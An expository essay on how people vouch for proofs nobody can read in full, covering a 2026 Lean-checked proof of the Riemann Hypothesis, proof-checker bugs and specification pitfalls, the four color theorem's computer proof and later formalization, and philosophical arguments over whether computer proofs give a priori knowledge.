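# Vouching for results no one can survey: computer-assisted proofs, interactive proofs and AI decisions

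## What it means to survey a proof and to vouch for a result

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines of computer code that no one had read. Within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities declared it correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

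That declaration came from the maintainers of Lean, a program that checks proofs, and Mathlib, a library of mathematics written in Lean. They wrote "We hereby certify" on the basis of running several programs over the code and comparing its conclusion with a statement already in Mathlib. Alpöge was more careful, writing "I believe I have" in the letter quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Two days after the release, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) answered the title of his *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* with "Probably". How strong a claim was anyone entitled to make?

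For most of the history of mathematics the question seldom came up, because the person who announced a theorem had usually written the proof, and other people could read it. It became a practical matter in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colors suffice for any map. Soon afterwards Thomas Tymoczko brought it into philosophy by arguing that such a proof changes what mathematicians can claim to know. From the 1980s computer scientists worked on the related problem of how a weak party can test the claims of a much stronger one that it has no reason to trust. AI systems now produce proofs, as well as answers and decisions that are not proofs, in quantities too large for people to read.

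### Surveying and vouching

To survey a proof is to read through it and check each step oneself. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, uses the example of the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. An odd number has the form 2k + 1 for some whole number k. Its square is 4k² + 4k + 1, which equals 2(2k² + 2k) + 1 and so has the same form. Anyone who can expand a bracket can survey this in a minute. Other proofs take a specialist months, so whether a proof is surveyable depends partly on the reader. But even at ten seconds a line, which is not long enough to check much, someone reading eight hours a day would need about sixteen years to get through 17 million lines.

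To vouch for a result is to assert it to others and accept responsibility for its being right. An author vouches for the results in a paper she signs, and her colleagues will hold a mistake against her. Someone who only mentions that a colleague claims to have a proof is not vouching for the result.

Vouching for a result has never strictly required surveying its proof. Mathematicians routinely cite published theorems without having read the proofs, relying on someone else having read them, if only the author and a referee. With the 17 million lines, they ultimately rely on a set of programs instead of a human reader.

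A number theory paper from August 2026 shows how finely people have begun to divide responsibility for a result. Its named author is Anthropic's AI model, Claude (2026). According to a note on the first page, the argument and its verification are Claude's, while Ralph Furman and Levent Alpöge studied the result, re-derived it independently and "take responsibility for its communication". In what looks like an earlier version, also by Claude, the note doesn't mention re-derivation. People who have re-derived a result can vouch for it in the traditional way, while those who have only studied it and set it in context are vouching for something narrower, perhaps that the paper is a fair account of work worth reading. It is unclear what responsibility for communication would involve if the theorem turned out to be false.

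### What a reader can get from a proof

A proof can give a reader confidence that the theorem is true, the ability to check each step, or an understanding of why it is true. These come almost together in the proof that the square of an odd number is odd, but they are still distinct. A pupil who takes the teacher's word has confidence. A pupil who works through the algebra has checked the steps, but may still not see why the result is true. An array of dots with an odd number of rows and the same number of columns shows why. Pairing off the rows leaves one row over, and pairing off the dots in that row leaves one dot over, so the total is odd.

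People can be confident in a result even without a proof. Riemann called his hypothesis "sehr wahrscheinlich" (very probable) and did not pursue a proof, as Claude recounts. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* adds that mathematicians had widely assumed it true for decades. So the announcement cannot have changed many minds about the hypothesis. The doubt was about the proof, which could be wrong even if the hypothesis was true.

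People can also check a proof without fully understanding it. In 2020 the Fields medalist Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to check a theorem about which he still had "some small lingering doubts". A team under Johan Commelin verified the proof with only minor corrections. According to Lean (2026), the project's own presentation, they did so "without fully understanding the proof". Still, the checking seems to have produced some understanding, since the team simplified the argument along the way and Scholze described the software as an assistant in finding a path through a jungle.

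Mathematicians disagree about whether a person may publish a proof that he does not understand. Brian Conrad told the *New York Times* that for Alpöge to do so was "frankly completely outrageous". Persiflage (2026) quotes the remark and rejects it in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on a mathematician's blog. Persiflage argues that a proof once could not exist without its author's understanding but now can, and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown his proof in the trash. The defense relies on the point that Alpöge was not claiming intellectual credit in the traditional sense. That seems right about credit, but Conrad's objection could also be about truth. There it has force only if the author's understanding was the main safeguard against error, which depends on what other checks there are.

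A reader of the blog replied that nobody understands the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups either (a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry), yet mathematicians accept it. The comparison helps less than it appears to, because people wrote that proof in pieces, and somebody once followed each piece.

### Formal proofs and what they leave to trust

The other checks begin with the formal proof, which is written in an exact logical language. Each step follows a fixed rule, and a machine can check that it does. Here is a three-line example.

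1. If 12 is a multiple of 4, then 12 is even. (assumption)
2. 12 is a multiple of 4. (assumption)
3. 12 is even. (from lines 1 and 2)

The rule used in line 3 lets one write "B" given "if A, then B" and "A". A program applies it by comparing strings of symbols. The part of line 1 after "if" must match line 2, and the part after "then" must match line 3. This comparison requires no knowledge of what a number is, so the program will also accept a derivation that begins "If 9 is a multiple of 3, then 9 is even" and ends "9 is even". Every step in that derivation follows the rule, but its first assumption is false, and checking the steps cannot reveal that.

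A proof assistant, such as Lean, Coq, HOL Light or Isabelle, is software in which people, and now AI models, write formal proofs. Nobody wants to write out every step at the level of those three lines, so most of the software is devoted to translating what the author typed, including shortcuts, into the full sequence of elementary steps. Only a small part, the kernel, determines whether each step is valid. This division is useful because if the translation contains a mistake, the kernel normally rejects the result and the author loses only some time.

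The kernel can be wrong, though. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, describes an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that Lean's kernel accepted in July 2026 because it left out one check. An independently written second kernel, in a version one week out of date, also accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug. Joachim Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, gives the usual advice to export a proof and run several checkers on it, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. The Collatz episode weakens that reasoning but doesn't refute it, because the false proof got past both programs only through two separate faults, and current versions would have caught it. Breitner has also written a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false statement. Its users still rely on the logic in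 which that proof is written and on the machine that runs the checker.

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a check to mean what people take it to mean: the kernel, the compiler that turns it into a running program, the hardware, the axioms and the statement being proved. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that an author can add an axiom, and so assume what he was supposed to prove, or leave the placeholder `sorry` where the proof of a lemma should be. A command that lists the axioms behind a theorem exposes the added axiom. Other shortcuts hand part of the verification to the compiler, which enlarges the trusted base. Understanding AI writes that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time. This is a little too strong, because it leaves out the axioms and the statement.

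A specification is the exact statement of what someone is to prove or achieve. A proof assistant takes it as given, so it deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still looks right, and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement.

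That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement with a sound kernel. A true specification that is weaker than the advertised theorem is more dangerous, because it can be proved. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in around 38 of those 290 the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Even if the kernel checks such code correctly, a reader can wrongly conclude that the main theorem has been verified.

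People therefore have to read the specification, even where they cannot read the proof. Often that is easy. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, reported a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis the year before the proof appeared, and a problem list from the American Institute of Mathematics gives it in a single line, with `sorry` in place of the proof. A statement that other people wrote in advance is also hard to rig. But a specification can be too long for a reader to take in comfortably. In November 2026, according to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

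A formal proof is one kind of certificate, which is data from an untrusted search that lets a simple checker confirm the result. A pair of factors is a smaller example. If someone claims that 8,051 is not prime and provides the factors 83 and 97, one multiplication confirms the claim. It doesn't matter whether the factors came from patient trial, a lucky guess or a program full of errors, because a wrong pair would fail the multiplication.

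### Testing a claim that has no certificate

Some abilities can't be proved in writing. Suppose a woman says she can tell two brands of cola apart. A tester tosses a coin out of her sight, pours one brand for heads and the other for tails, and hands her the glass. She names the brand. They do this 20 times, and she passes if she is right every time.

In computer science terms, the woman is the prover, the powerful but untrusted party that makes a claim, and the tester is the verifier, the weaker party that checks it. The tester need not be able to taste the difference. Completeness is the guarantee that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted. The test is complete because a taster who never errs always passes. Soundness is the guarantee that the verifier accepts a false claim with at most a stated small probability, whatever the prover does. If the woman cannot taste the difference,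 she learns nothing about the coin from the glass, so each answer has a one-in-two chance of being right whatever strategy she uses. The tosses are independent, so her chance of passing is (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. Ten more rounds would bring it below one in a billion.

That number is the chance that a guesser passes, which is easily confused with the chance that a person who has passed was guessing. If a million guessers took the test, about one would pass on average, and anyone who met only that one would be badly misled. The number also depends on the tester's care. If one brand is served colder than the other, the calculation no longer applies.

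The test as it stands also doesn't suit a good but fallible taster. Someone who is right 95 percent of the time gets all 20 glasses right in only about 36 percent of attempts. If the tester lowered the pass mark to 18, that taster would pass about 92 percent of the time, but a guesser's chance would rise to roughly 1 in 5,000. More rounds would improve both figures. But the tester first has to decide whether "can tell them apart" means always or nearly always, which is again the problem of specification.

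By the end, the tester has good grounds for confidence but no idea how the woman does it. A friend who was not in the room has weaker grounds, since he must take the tester's word about the coin and the glasses. A formal proof is better in this respect because anyone with the file and a big enough computer can repeat the check.

When nobody has surveyed a result, one can ask what people checked, how they checked it, against which statement, on which assumptions, and who answers for it. In the tasting, the tester compared twenty answers with a record of coin tosses. The statement was that this woman can tell these two brands apart, the assumptions were a fair coin and glasses that gave nothing away, and the tester answers for the result. The tester may say that a guesser would have had less than one chance in a million of matching the record, but not that the woman would do as well with a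 third brand. For the Riemann Hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities set out their checks and the statement in some detail. It is harder to say who answers for the result, because their declaration carries the names of the two communities and the two organizations that endorsed it, but not of any individual.

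## The four color theorem: how a proof by computer was made, doubted and rechecked

Four colors are enough to color any map on a flat sheet so that neighboring countries have different colors. Each country has to be in one piece, and two countries count as neighbors only if they share a stretch of border, not just a point. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852 while coloring the counties of England. Mathematicians took 124 years to answer it and nearly thirty more to check the answer.

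The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some maps need five colors, and pick one of them with the fewest countries. Four colors are then enough for any map with fewer countries than this minimal counterexample. The proof aims to show that the minimal counterexample cannot exist.

A graph is easier to work with than a map. Each country becomes a point (a vertex), and a line (an edge) joins the vertices of neighboring countries. Coloring the map now means coloring the vertices so that no edge has the same color at both ends. Extra edges can only make this harder, so one can keep adding them until they divide the whole plane, including the outside, into triangles. The result is called a triangulation. The degree of a vertex is the number of edges that meet there.

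### Kempe's argument and the gap in it

Each vertex gets a charge of 6 minus its degree, so a vertex of degree 5 has charge 1, one of degree 6 has charge 0 and one of degree 7 has charge −1. With V vertices, E edges and F triangles, the charges add up to 6V − 2E, because every edge adds one to the degree of two vertices. Each triangle has three edges and each edge borders two triangles, so 3F = 2E. Putting this into Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, gives E = 3V − 6. The total charge is therefore 6V − 2(3V − 6) = 12, whatever the triangulation. Since 12 is positive, some vertex has positive charge and therefore degree 5 or less.

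Alfred Kempe, a barrister, built a proof on this fact in 1879. As Wilson (2016) recounts in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, the proof was wrong, but the eventual proof reused much of it. Kempe removed a vertex of degree 5 or less from a minimal counterexample and four-colored the rest, which is possible because the rest is smaller. He then tried to put the vertex back. If it has degree 3 or less, its neighbors use at most three colors, so the fourth is free. The whole graph then has a four-coloring, which is a contradiction. An arrangement that can be excluded from a minimal counterexample in this way is called reducible.

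Degree 4 takes more work. Suppose the four neighbors, in order around the missing vertex, are red, blue, green and yellow. The red neighbor belongs to a red-green chain, which consists of every vertex one can reach from it by stepping only on red and green vertices. If this chain leaves out the green neighbor, swapping red and green throughout the chain keeps the coloring valid and frees red for the missing vertex. If the chain includes the green neighbor, it forms a closed loop with the missing vertex that separates the blue neighbor from the yellow one. No blue-yellow chain can cross this loop, so swapping blue and yellow in the chain that starts at the blue neighbor frees blue.

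At degree 5 the argument breaks down. Let the neighbors, in order, be A (red), B (green), C (red), D (blue) and E (yellow). Kempe could assume that a green-blue chain connects B to D and that a green-yellow chain connects B to E, since otherwise a single swap frees green. The chain from B to D cuts C off from E, so a red-yellow swap can turn C yellow. The chain from B to E cuts A off from D, so a red-blue swap can turn A blue. Kempe made both swaps, which seems to free red.

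Either swap works alone. But the two chains can cross at a green vertex, and then the swap at C may turn some yellow vertices in the chain from B to E red. This breaks the chain, and a red-blue chain from A may pass through the gap to D. Swapping its colors turns D red, so red is not free. Percy Heawood pointed out the error in 1890 and saved enough of the argument to prove that five colors always suffice. Kempe's proof was short enough for anyone in the field to survey, but its readers had missed the error for eleven years.

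### Unavoidable sets and reducible configurations

To repair the argument, mathematicians stopped relying on a single vertex of degree 5 and looked for larger pieces. A configuration is a small group of connected vertices with specified degrees. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every triangulation contains at least one of them. Finding an unavoidable set of reducible configurations would prove the theorem, because a minimal counterexample would have to contain one of them, but it cannot contain a reducible configuration.

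Discharging, a method due to Heinrich Heesch, is the standard way to show that a set is unavoidable. One moves charge between vertices by fixed rules, which keeps the total at 12, and asks where positive charge can end up. Appel and Haken gave a small example in *Scientific American* in 1977. Vertices of degree 4 or less have already been ruled out, so every vertex has degree at least 5. Each vertex of degree 5 gives a charge of 1/5 to every neighbor of degree 7 or more. The claim is that every such triangulation contains either two adjacent vertices of degree 5 or a vertex of degree 5 next to one of degree 6.

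Suppose a triangulation contains neither pair. Then all five neighbors of a degree-5 vertex have degree 7 or more, so it gives away its whole charge and ends at 0. A vertex of degree 6 starts at 0 and stays there. A vertex of degree 7 starts at −1 and becomes positive only if at least six of its neighbors have degree 5. Its neighbors form a ring of seven, so two of those six would be adjacent, which contradicts the assumption. A vertex of degree 8 starts at −2 and can receive at most 8/5, so it stays negative, and the shortfall grows with degree. No vertex ends with positive charge, yet the total is 12, so one of the two pairs must be present.

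This does not prove the theorem, because neither pair is reducible. George Birkhoff found the first useful reducible configuration in 1913. It consists of four vertices of degree 5, arranged as two triangles with a common edge, inside a ring of six other vertices. The ring has 31 essentially different colorings. Sixteen of them extend directly to the four vertices inside, and swapping colors along chains outside the ring converts each of the other fifteen into a coloring that extends.

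Thomas (1998), in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, works through one of the fifteen colorings. Suppose the ring vertices, in order, are red, blue, red, green, red and blue. Three of the inner vertices are adjacent to one another, and each has both a red and a blue neighbor on the ring. Only green and yellow are left for these three vertices, so the coloring does not extend. If a red-yellow chain outside the ring connects ring vertices 1 and 3, it encloses vertex 2, which can then change from blue to green without affecting the rest of the ring. If there is no such chain, vertex 1 can turn yellow while vertex 3 stays red. The new coloring extends in both cases.

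None of this is difficult, but there is a lot of it. The number of ring colorings roughly triples with each extra vertex and reaches 199,291 for a ring of fourteen vertices. If color swaps alone are not enough, one can sometimes replace the configuration with a smaller piece instead of deleting it, which leaves fewer ring colorings to deal with.

### What the computer did and what people did

Heesch thought that a suitable set existed and might have about 10,000 members. He and Karl Dürre, who wrote the first program for testing reducibility, estimated that checking them all could take 50,000 hours of computing. In September 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who ran the computer center at Brookhaven National Laboratory, showed that the whole theorem would follow if one particular configuration passed the basic reducibility test. Heesch recognized it from his list of configurations that had passed. Shimamoto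 asked for a new run anyway, and after 26 hours the configuration failed the test.

Most people in the field were collecting reducible configurations in the hope of assembling an unavoidable set from them, but Haken aimed for the unavoidable set first. He and Appel avoided configurations with certain features that Heesch had never seen in a reducible one, and left testing for reducibility until late. From 1972 they developed a discharging program. By the end of 1975 every improvement meant restructuring the program, so they discarded it and did the discharging by hand. The proof therefore rests on a very large hand calculation as well as on computer work.

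The final procedure had 487 discharging rules. Haken, Appel and Haken's daughter Dorothea analyzed some 10,000 neighborhoods of positively charged vertices by hand, while the computers tested more than 2,000 configurations for reducibility. The testing programs came out of work with John Koch, a graduate student. The project used about 1,200 hours of computer time on three machines. Wilson reports their estimate that a person working full-time would need about five years to check the output for one of the harder configurations by hand.

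If a configuration had not passed within 90 minutes on one IBM model, or 30 on a faster one, Appel and Haken abandoned it and found a replacement. This was legitimate because failing the test shows only that these methods cannot reduce a configuration, not that it is irreducible. How they found the rules doesn't matter either, because a checker needs to confirm only that the final set is unavoidable and that each member is reducible.

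For each configuration, the programs had to show that every coloring of the rest of a minimal counterexample could be extended to the configuration, after color swaps if necessary. Some accounts say loosely that the computer checked the "4-colorability" of each configuration. That would have been easy, since a single coloring shows that a small map is four-colorable, but it would not have helped prove the theorem.

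Different versions of the proof have different numbers of configurations. According to Wilson, the preprint of July 1976 had 1,936. Appel and Haken then removed repeats and configurations that contained smaller ones, which left 1,482 in the version published in December 1977, and they later reduced the number to 1,405. Thomas gives 1,476 without saying which version he means. Some sources give 1,834, which matches none of the versions in Wilson's history.

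### First checks and first reactions

In late June 1976 Appel put a notice on the department blackboard: "Modulo careful checking it appears that four colors suffice." He was due to leave for France in about five weeks, and the families helped with the checking. His daughter Laurel went through 700 pages of detailed working and found about 800 mistakes. Most were typos, and she corrected all but fifty herself. Correcting those fifty took five days.

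Haken found it reassuring that if a configuration turned out not to be reducible, he could quickly find others to replace it. Lipton (2009), in *The Four Color Theorem*, remembers Haken telling him so before a talk at Yale, and compares the proof to an over-engineered bridge. Having replacements available is a good reason to think that isolated mistakes can be repaired, but it helps less if the testing program is faulty, because the fault could affect the replacements too.

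The *Illinois Journal of Mathematics* chose two referees. Frank Allaire, who was close to a proof of his own, refereed the reducibility part, and Appel and Haken report that the referees checked it with an independent program. Jean Mayer refereed the discharging part. Appel spent much of his stay in France going through it with him step by step and answering his questions. This was probably an excellent way to find errors, but it made the check of the discharging less independent than the check of the reducibility.

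When Haken presented the proof in Toronto in August 1976, one observer expected an ovation, but the audience applauded only politely. Mathematicians told the observer that they were uneasy about the computer, and some seemed to hope for an error in the printouts. The head of one department would not let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. He said the problem had been solved by the wrong means, and no first-rate mathematician would now look for a decent proof. But William Tutte, a leading graph theorist who had recently doubted that the method would work, celebrated the result in verse. His support counted for a lot, though it came so quickly that he can hardly have relied on a full check of the proof.

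Another computer proof may have followed in late 1977. Calude (2001), in *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time*, credits it to Allaire and says it used a better discharging method and less computer time. But her survey is unreliable on dates. It places Heesch's introduction of discharging in 1976, seven years after he published it.

### Where the errors were

By the early 1980s there were rumors of a serious error in the proof. They probably began with Ulrich Schmidt, a German student who checked part of the proof for his master's thesis and found a mistake that took Haken two weeks to correct. Besides misprints, Wilson mentions only one other error, in the drawing of a configuration. Appel and Haken answered the rumors in a 1986 article, and in 1989 they published a book-length version of the proof with the known errors corrected.

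Schmidt had been checking the discharging, which people had done by hand. Gonthier's 2005 report on a formal proof, *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, also places the several small errors in the manual case analysis. So the known errors were in the part that a skeptic about computers should have trusted more. This suggests that critics who objected to the computer were objecting to the wrong part of the proof, though it doesn't show that the programs were correct, since errors in a program may be harder to notice.

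Appel and Haken had written that a person could check the discharging by hand in a couple of months. Schmidt had a year and checked about 40 percent of the paper's first part. Appel and Haken conceded in 1986 that few mathematicians had read the papers in any detail. A reader had to go through 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, and 400 pages on microfiche. Thomas wrote in 1998 that, as far as he knew, nobody had independently verified all of the hand-checkable part.

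### A simpler proof with more computing in it

In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas set out to check the Appel-Haken proof. They gave up after a week and spent a year finding their own proof, which they published in 1997. It follows the same plan, but its unavoidable set has 633 configurations and its discharging uses 32 rules instead of 487.

They also used a computer for the discharging, because their main worry had been the work done by hand. They wrote the unavoidability argument as about 13,000 lines in a formal language, so that a program could verify each step and a person could in principle read any line. Both parts of the proof ran in a few hours on ordinary machines. Two of Thomas's students, Tom Fowler and Christopher Carl Heckman, verified one part each, Heckman with his own program in a different language. Gašper Fijavž, a student elsewhere,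 wrote programs that confirmed both parts.

This meant that readers no longer had to trust a huge manual case analysis. They still had to trust a paper proof of ordinary length, the programs, and the compilers and hardware used to run them. Thomas admits that he and his colleagues had not proved the compiler correct or the hardware infallible, and that these "have to be taken on faith". He argues that a machine error is extremely unlikely to recur in the same way on every compiler and operating system, compared with the chance of a person making a mistake while checking as many cases.

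That seems right about machine errors, but repeated runs do little to rule out a mistake in the program itself, which will give the same wrong answer on every machine. Gonthier makes this objection in *Formal Proof* (2008). Independent programs, such as the separate checkers for Lean, are much better evidence, but their programmers can still share a misunderstanding of what the programs are supposed to establish.

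### The formal proof

The computer scientist John McCarthy had already proposed, in a 1986 draft *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer*, to make the proof more convincing by giving the computer more to do. A single run of one program would settle the theorem, and a separate machine-checked proof would establish that the program outputs yes only if the theorem is true.

Georges Gonthier, of Microsoft Research, came close to this almost twenty years later with the proof assistant Coq. He began in 2000 with a smaller aim, a formal proof that part of the 1997 code was correct. He succeeded, but then had to ask whether he had properly stated what it meant for the code to be correct. He therefore formalized the whole proof of the theorem. The statement about the code then becomes a step in that proof, and if it is wrong in a way that matters, the later steps will fail.

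Coq was well suited to this because its logic includes a small programming language, and a computation can count as part of a proof. Gonthier wrote a reducibility checker in that language and proved, once, that any configuration it accepts is reducible. The proof for each configuration then has only two steps, applying this general result and running the checker. For one configuration with a ring of fourteen, these steps replace a written argument of over 20 million cases. Benjamin Werner worked with him on the correctness of this part. The complete proof was about 60,000 lines long, and Coq took three days to check it.

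The graph theory was harder to formalize than the programs. Facts that anyone would accept from a picture, such as what happens when one cuts a map along a closed loop and glues it back together, took years to put into a form that Coq could check. The 1997 proof had used a "folklore" result to show that a configuration fits into a larger map, and Gonthier replaced that step with a formal argument.

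The main part of Gonthier's proof established a theorem about hypermaps, a combinatorial stand-in for maps. A skeptic could trust Coq to check the proof but would still have had to study about 5,000 lines of definitions to confirm that the statement was the four color theorem. Gonthier therefore went on to prove the version about regions of the plane. By the count in his 2008 article, its statement depends on about 40 lines of elementary topology and 100 lines of axioms for the real numbers. He also constructed a model of those axioms within Coq to show that they don't contradict one another.

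His formal proof meant that readers no longer had to trust the custom programs or the paper argument. They still have to trust the processor, the operating system, Coq and the compiler that built it, along with Coq's logic and the short formal statement of the theorem. None of the software was written for this theorem, and people constantly test it on other work. Coq can also store the finished proof for another program to check.

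It is hard to say which of these steps settled the matter. Wilson writes that after the formal proof the doubters could at last consider the problem solved. Gonthier more modestly says that the 1997 proof and the 1989 book had already cleared up most doubts about the theorem's truth. None of the proofs explained why four colors are enough. The mathematician Ian Stewart had complained that the answer looked like "a kind of monstrous coincidence", and Gonthier's proof uses the same 633 configurations as the 1997 proof.

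## Whether a computer proof gives mathematical knowledge or experimental evidence

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko accepted that mathematicians knew the four color theorem to be true, but argued that they knew it differently from other theorems because they had learned it partly from an experiment. He also argued that to keep calling it a theorem, they would have to change what they meant by a proof.

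Tymoczko's argument uses an old distinction. A justification is a priori if its force does not depend on experience. The proof that the square of an odd number is odd is a priori in this sense. A reader has to see the proof to follow it, but no step in it reports an observation. The justification for believing that a drug works is empirical, because it depends on what happened to the patients. *Revisiting ‘The New 4CT Problem’* (McEvoy 2022) calls it the traditional view that proofs give certain, a priori knowledge and that people can survey them. Earlier critics of this view, such as Mill and Quine, had general doubts about the a priori, whereas Tymoczko could point to a particular proof.

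### Tymoczko's argument

The argument has six steps, pieced together from Secco and Pereira's *Proofs Versus Experiments* (2017) and Duede and Davey's *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024).

1. A traditional proof convinces mathematicians, they can survey it, and they could write it out formally.
2. The proof of the four color theorem is convincing and formalizable, but nobody can survey the computer's part of it.
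3. Mathematicians accept that part because they believe that carefully written programs reliably output true claims.
4. This belief about programs is empirical. It depends on engineering and on experience with machines.
5. If someone needs an empirical premise to know something, she knows it only empirically.
6. So mathematicians know the four color theorem only empirically.

Tymoczko concluded from this that mathematicians would have to give up four beliefs: that all theorems are a priori, that mathematics has no empirical content, that it relies on proofs and never on experiments, and that its theorems are more certain than anything in natural science.

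As Secco and Pereira point out, he was inconsistent about what it means to survey a proof. Sometimes he meant taking it in at a glance, and sometimes checking every step. Many long hand proofs are unsurveyable in the first sense. But the argument needs the second sense, and step 2 holds in that sense because no one could get through the reducibility calculations in a lifetime.

Calling the computer run an experiment is the weakest part of the argument. Wittgenstein had insisted that calculation is not an experiment, and the philosopher Shelley Stillwell later explained the difference in terms of repetition. If a chemist repeats an experiment and gets a different result, both results may be genuine, but if someone repeats a sum and gets a different answer, at least one of the answers is wrong. By this test, Appel and Haken's programs were calculating. (Stuart Shanker, who also started from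 Wittgenstein, concluded in 1987 that the computer work was an experiment and that the four color theorem therefore had no proof at all.) But Tymoczko could drop the word "experiment" and keep his conclusion, because mathematicians would still need a reason to believe that the machine calculated correctly, and according to step 4 that reason is empirical.

### Trust in ordinary proofs

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that the same reasoning applies to proofs without computers. Suppose someone multiplies 83 by 97 on paper and gets 8,051. To be convinced by her calculation, she must believe that she made no slips and that the figure on the last line is the one she arrived at. These beliefs are empirical because they are about a particular person and a particular piece of paper. By step 5, then, she knows only empirically that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Detlefsen and Luker accepted this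 conclusion. They said that mathematics had always been partly empirical and that Appel and Haken had introduced nothing philosophically new.

Tymoczko cannot easily resist this reply, because it uses his own premises. The proof's history also supports it, since the known errors were in the hand calculations. Appel later said that when Haken's son presented the proof at Berkeley in 1977, listeners over forty could not be convinced that a proof by computer was correct, and those under forty could not be convinced that 700 pages of hand calculations were correct.

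Dag Prawitz argued in 2008 that a computer proof need not be less certain than other proofs. He agreed with Tymoczko that people know a theorem proved this way only empirically, but he thought that a computer's report of having found a proof could be more trustworthy than a person's. On his view, we can infer very little about how strong the grounds are from the fact that they are empirical.

### Teller on proofs and checking

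Paul Teller, also writing in 1980, objected to step 1. He held that an argument is a proof because of how its steps follow from one another, and that surveying it is only how people find out whether it is a proof. Most people cannot follow Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but they do not conclude that he proved it in some new sense of the word. Teller argued that if a computer uses the same methods of proof as mathematicians do, it produces a proof in the old sense. There may be good reason to worry that the proof contains an error, but that is a worry about whether it is correct.

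This is a good answer to the claim that the concept of proof has to change, but a much weaker one to the conclusion that mathematicians know the theorem only empirically. Tymoczko complained that no mathematician had seen a proof of the theorem, "nor has any seen a proof that it has a proof." Teller can say that the proof exists whether or not anyone has seen it, but that doesn't explain how anyone knows it exists.

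Swart (1980) tried to accommodate both views, arguing that mathematical truths are a priori however people arrive at them but also proposing a new category between conjecture and theorem. He at least recognized, with this proposal, that what is true can differ from what people are in a position to assert.

### Burge's comparison with memory

Tyler Burge's 1998 reply disputes step 3. He denied that mathematicians who rely on the computer use its reliability as a premise.

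Suppose a mathematician halfway through a long proof needs a lemma that she remembers proving yesterday, so she uses it and continues. Her ground for the lemma is the reasoning she remembers, and she relies on memory only to keep that reasoning available. She doesn't argue "my memory is usually right, I remember proving the lemma, so the lemma is probably true." If that were her argument, as Duede and Davey remark, mathematical papers would have to be full of claims about their authors' memories.

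Burge calls memory a resource for rationality, and holds that such resources "are, other things equal, to be believed." A mathematician can therefore use a lemma from yesterday without first testing her memory. This entitlement is a default, and she can lose it, for instance by finding that she has misremembered other things that morning. Reading a thermometer is different, because she is then learning about the world from an instrument and isn't just continuing to reason.

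Burge treats Appel and Haken's computer like memory. In his view, it did what they would have done, only faster and without getting tired. They were entitled to accept its output as long as they had no reason to think it was malfunctioning, and their ground for the theorem was the mathematics the computer carried out. So their knowledge was a priori, though not infallible.

Other analyses include the machine's reliability in the argument. *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics* sets out the proof so that the step from the computer's results to the theorem depends on the warrant that the programming was correct and the hardware had no defects. The general reliability of the technology supports this warrant. For Burge, these conditions must hold, but the mathematician does not have to establish them first.

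Duede and Davey call the property that makes the computer like memory "mathematical transparency." A computation is mathematically transparent if its users know at each point what reasoning step it is carrying out. Appel and Haken did not have to watch the machine work, but they could in principle have said which configuration it was working on and what it was doing with it. Duede and Davey borrow two conditions from the philosopher Kathleen Creel: that people know and understand the procedure, and that they can see how the code carries it out. In a footnote to an early version of their paper, they say that "mathematically transparent" is not Burge's own term, though they think it fits the spirit of his view.

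That early version correctly describes the program as testing for reducibility, while the later one repeats the loose claim that it was checking for four-colorability. The slip doesn't damage the argument, because the reducibility test is just as intelligible. But it does show that transparency is relative to the user, since the program was transparent to Appel and Haken but apparently less so to some of the people who have written about it.

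The comparison with memory has another weakness. People trust their memories without testing them first, but nobody trusts a new program that way. Anyone who has written programs expects a new one to contain mistakes, which is already a reason for doubt, and Appel and Haken tested theirs. Duede and Davey reply that the tests establish that the machine can do our reasoning for us, and that once it is doing so, the ground for the theorem is purely mathematical. One can separate the tests from the ground for the theorem in this way, but that seems a thin basis for the difference between a priori and empirical knowledge.

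### A genius, a neural network and a checker

Burge also considers a mathematical genius whose explanations are too obscure for anyone to follow. If she has always been right, that is a good reason to believe her next claim. This reason is inductive, and Burge thinks it is a different kind of warrant from the one Appel and Haken had. Duede and Davey add that believing the genius on this basis does not amount to mathematical knowledge, though they are unsure whether Burge would agree.

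They think that a neural network is in the genius's position. People understand the training procedure, which adjusts numerical weights by known rules to reduce errors. But the trained network is opaque, because no one can tell from its weights what procedure it follows, even though anyone can print them out. Suppose mathematicians trained a network to recognize reducible configurations, found no errors in its test results, and then ran it on Appel and Haken's whole list. If it classified every configuration as reducible, they would have strong evidence for the four color theorem, but not a proof.

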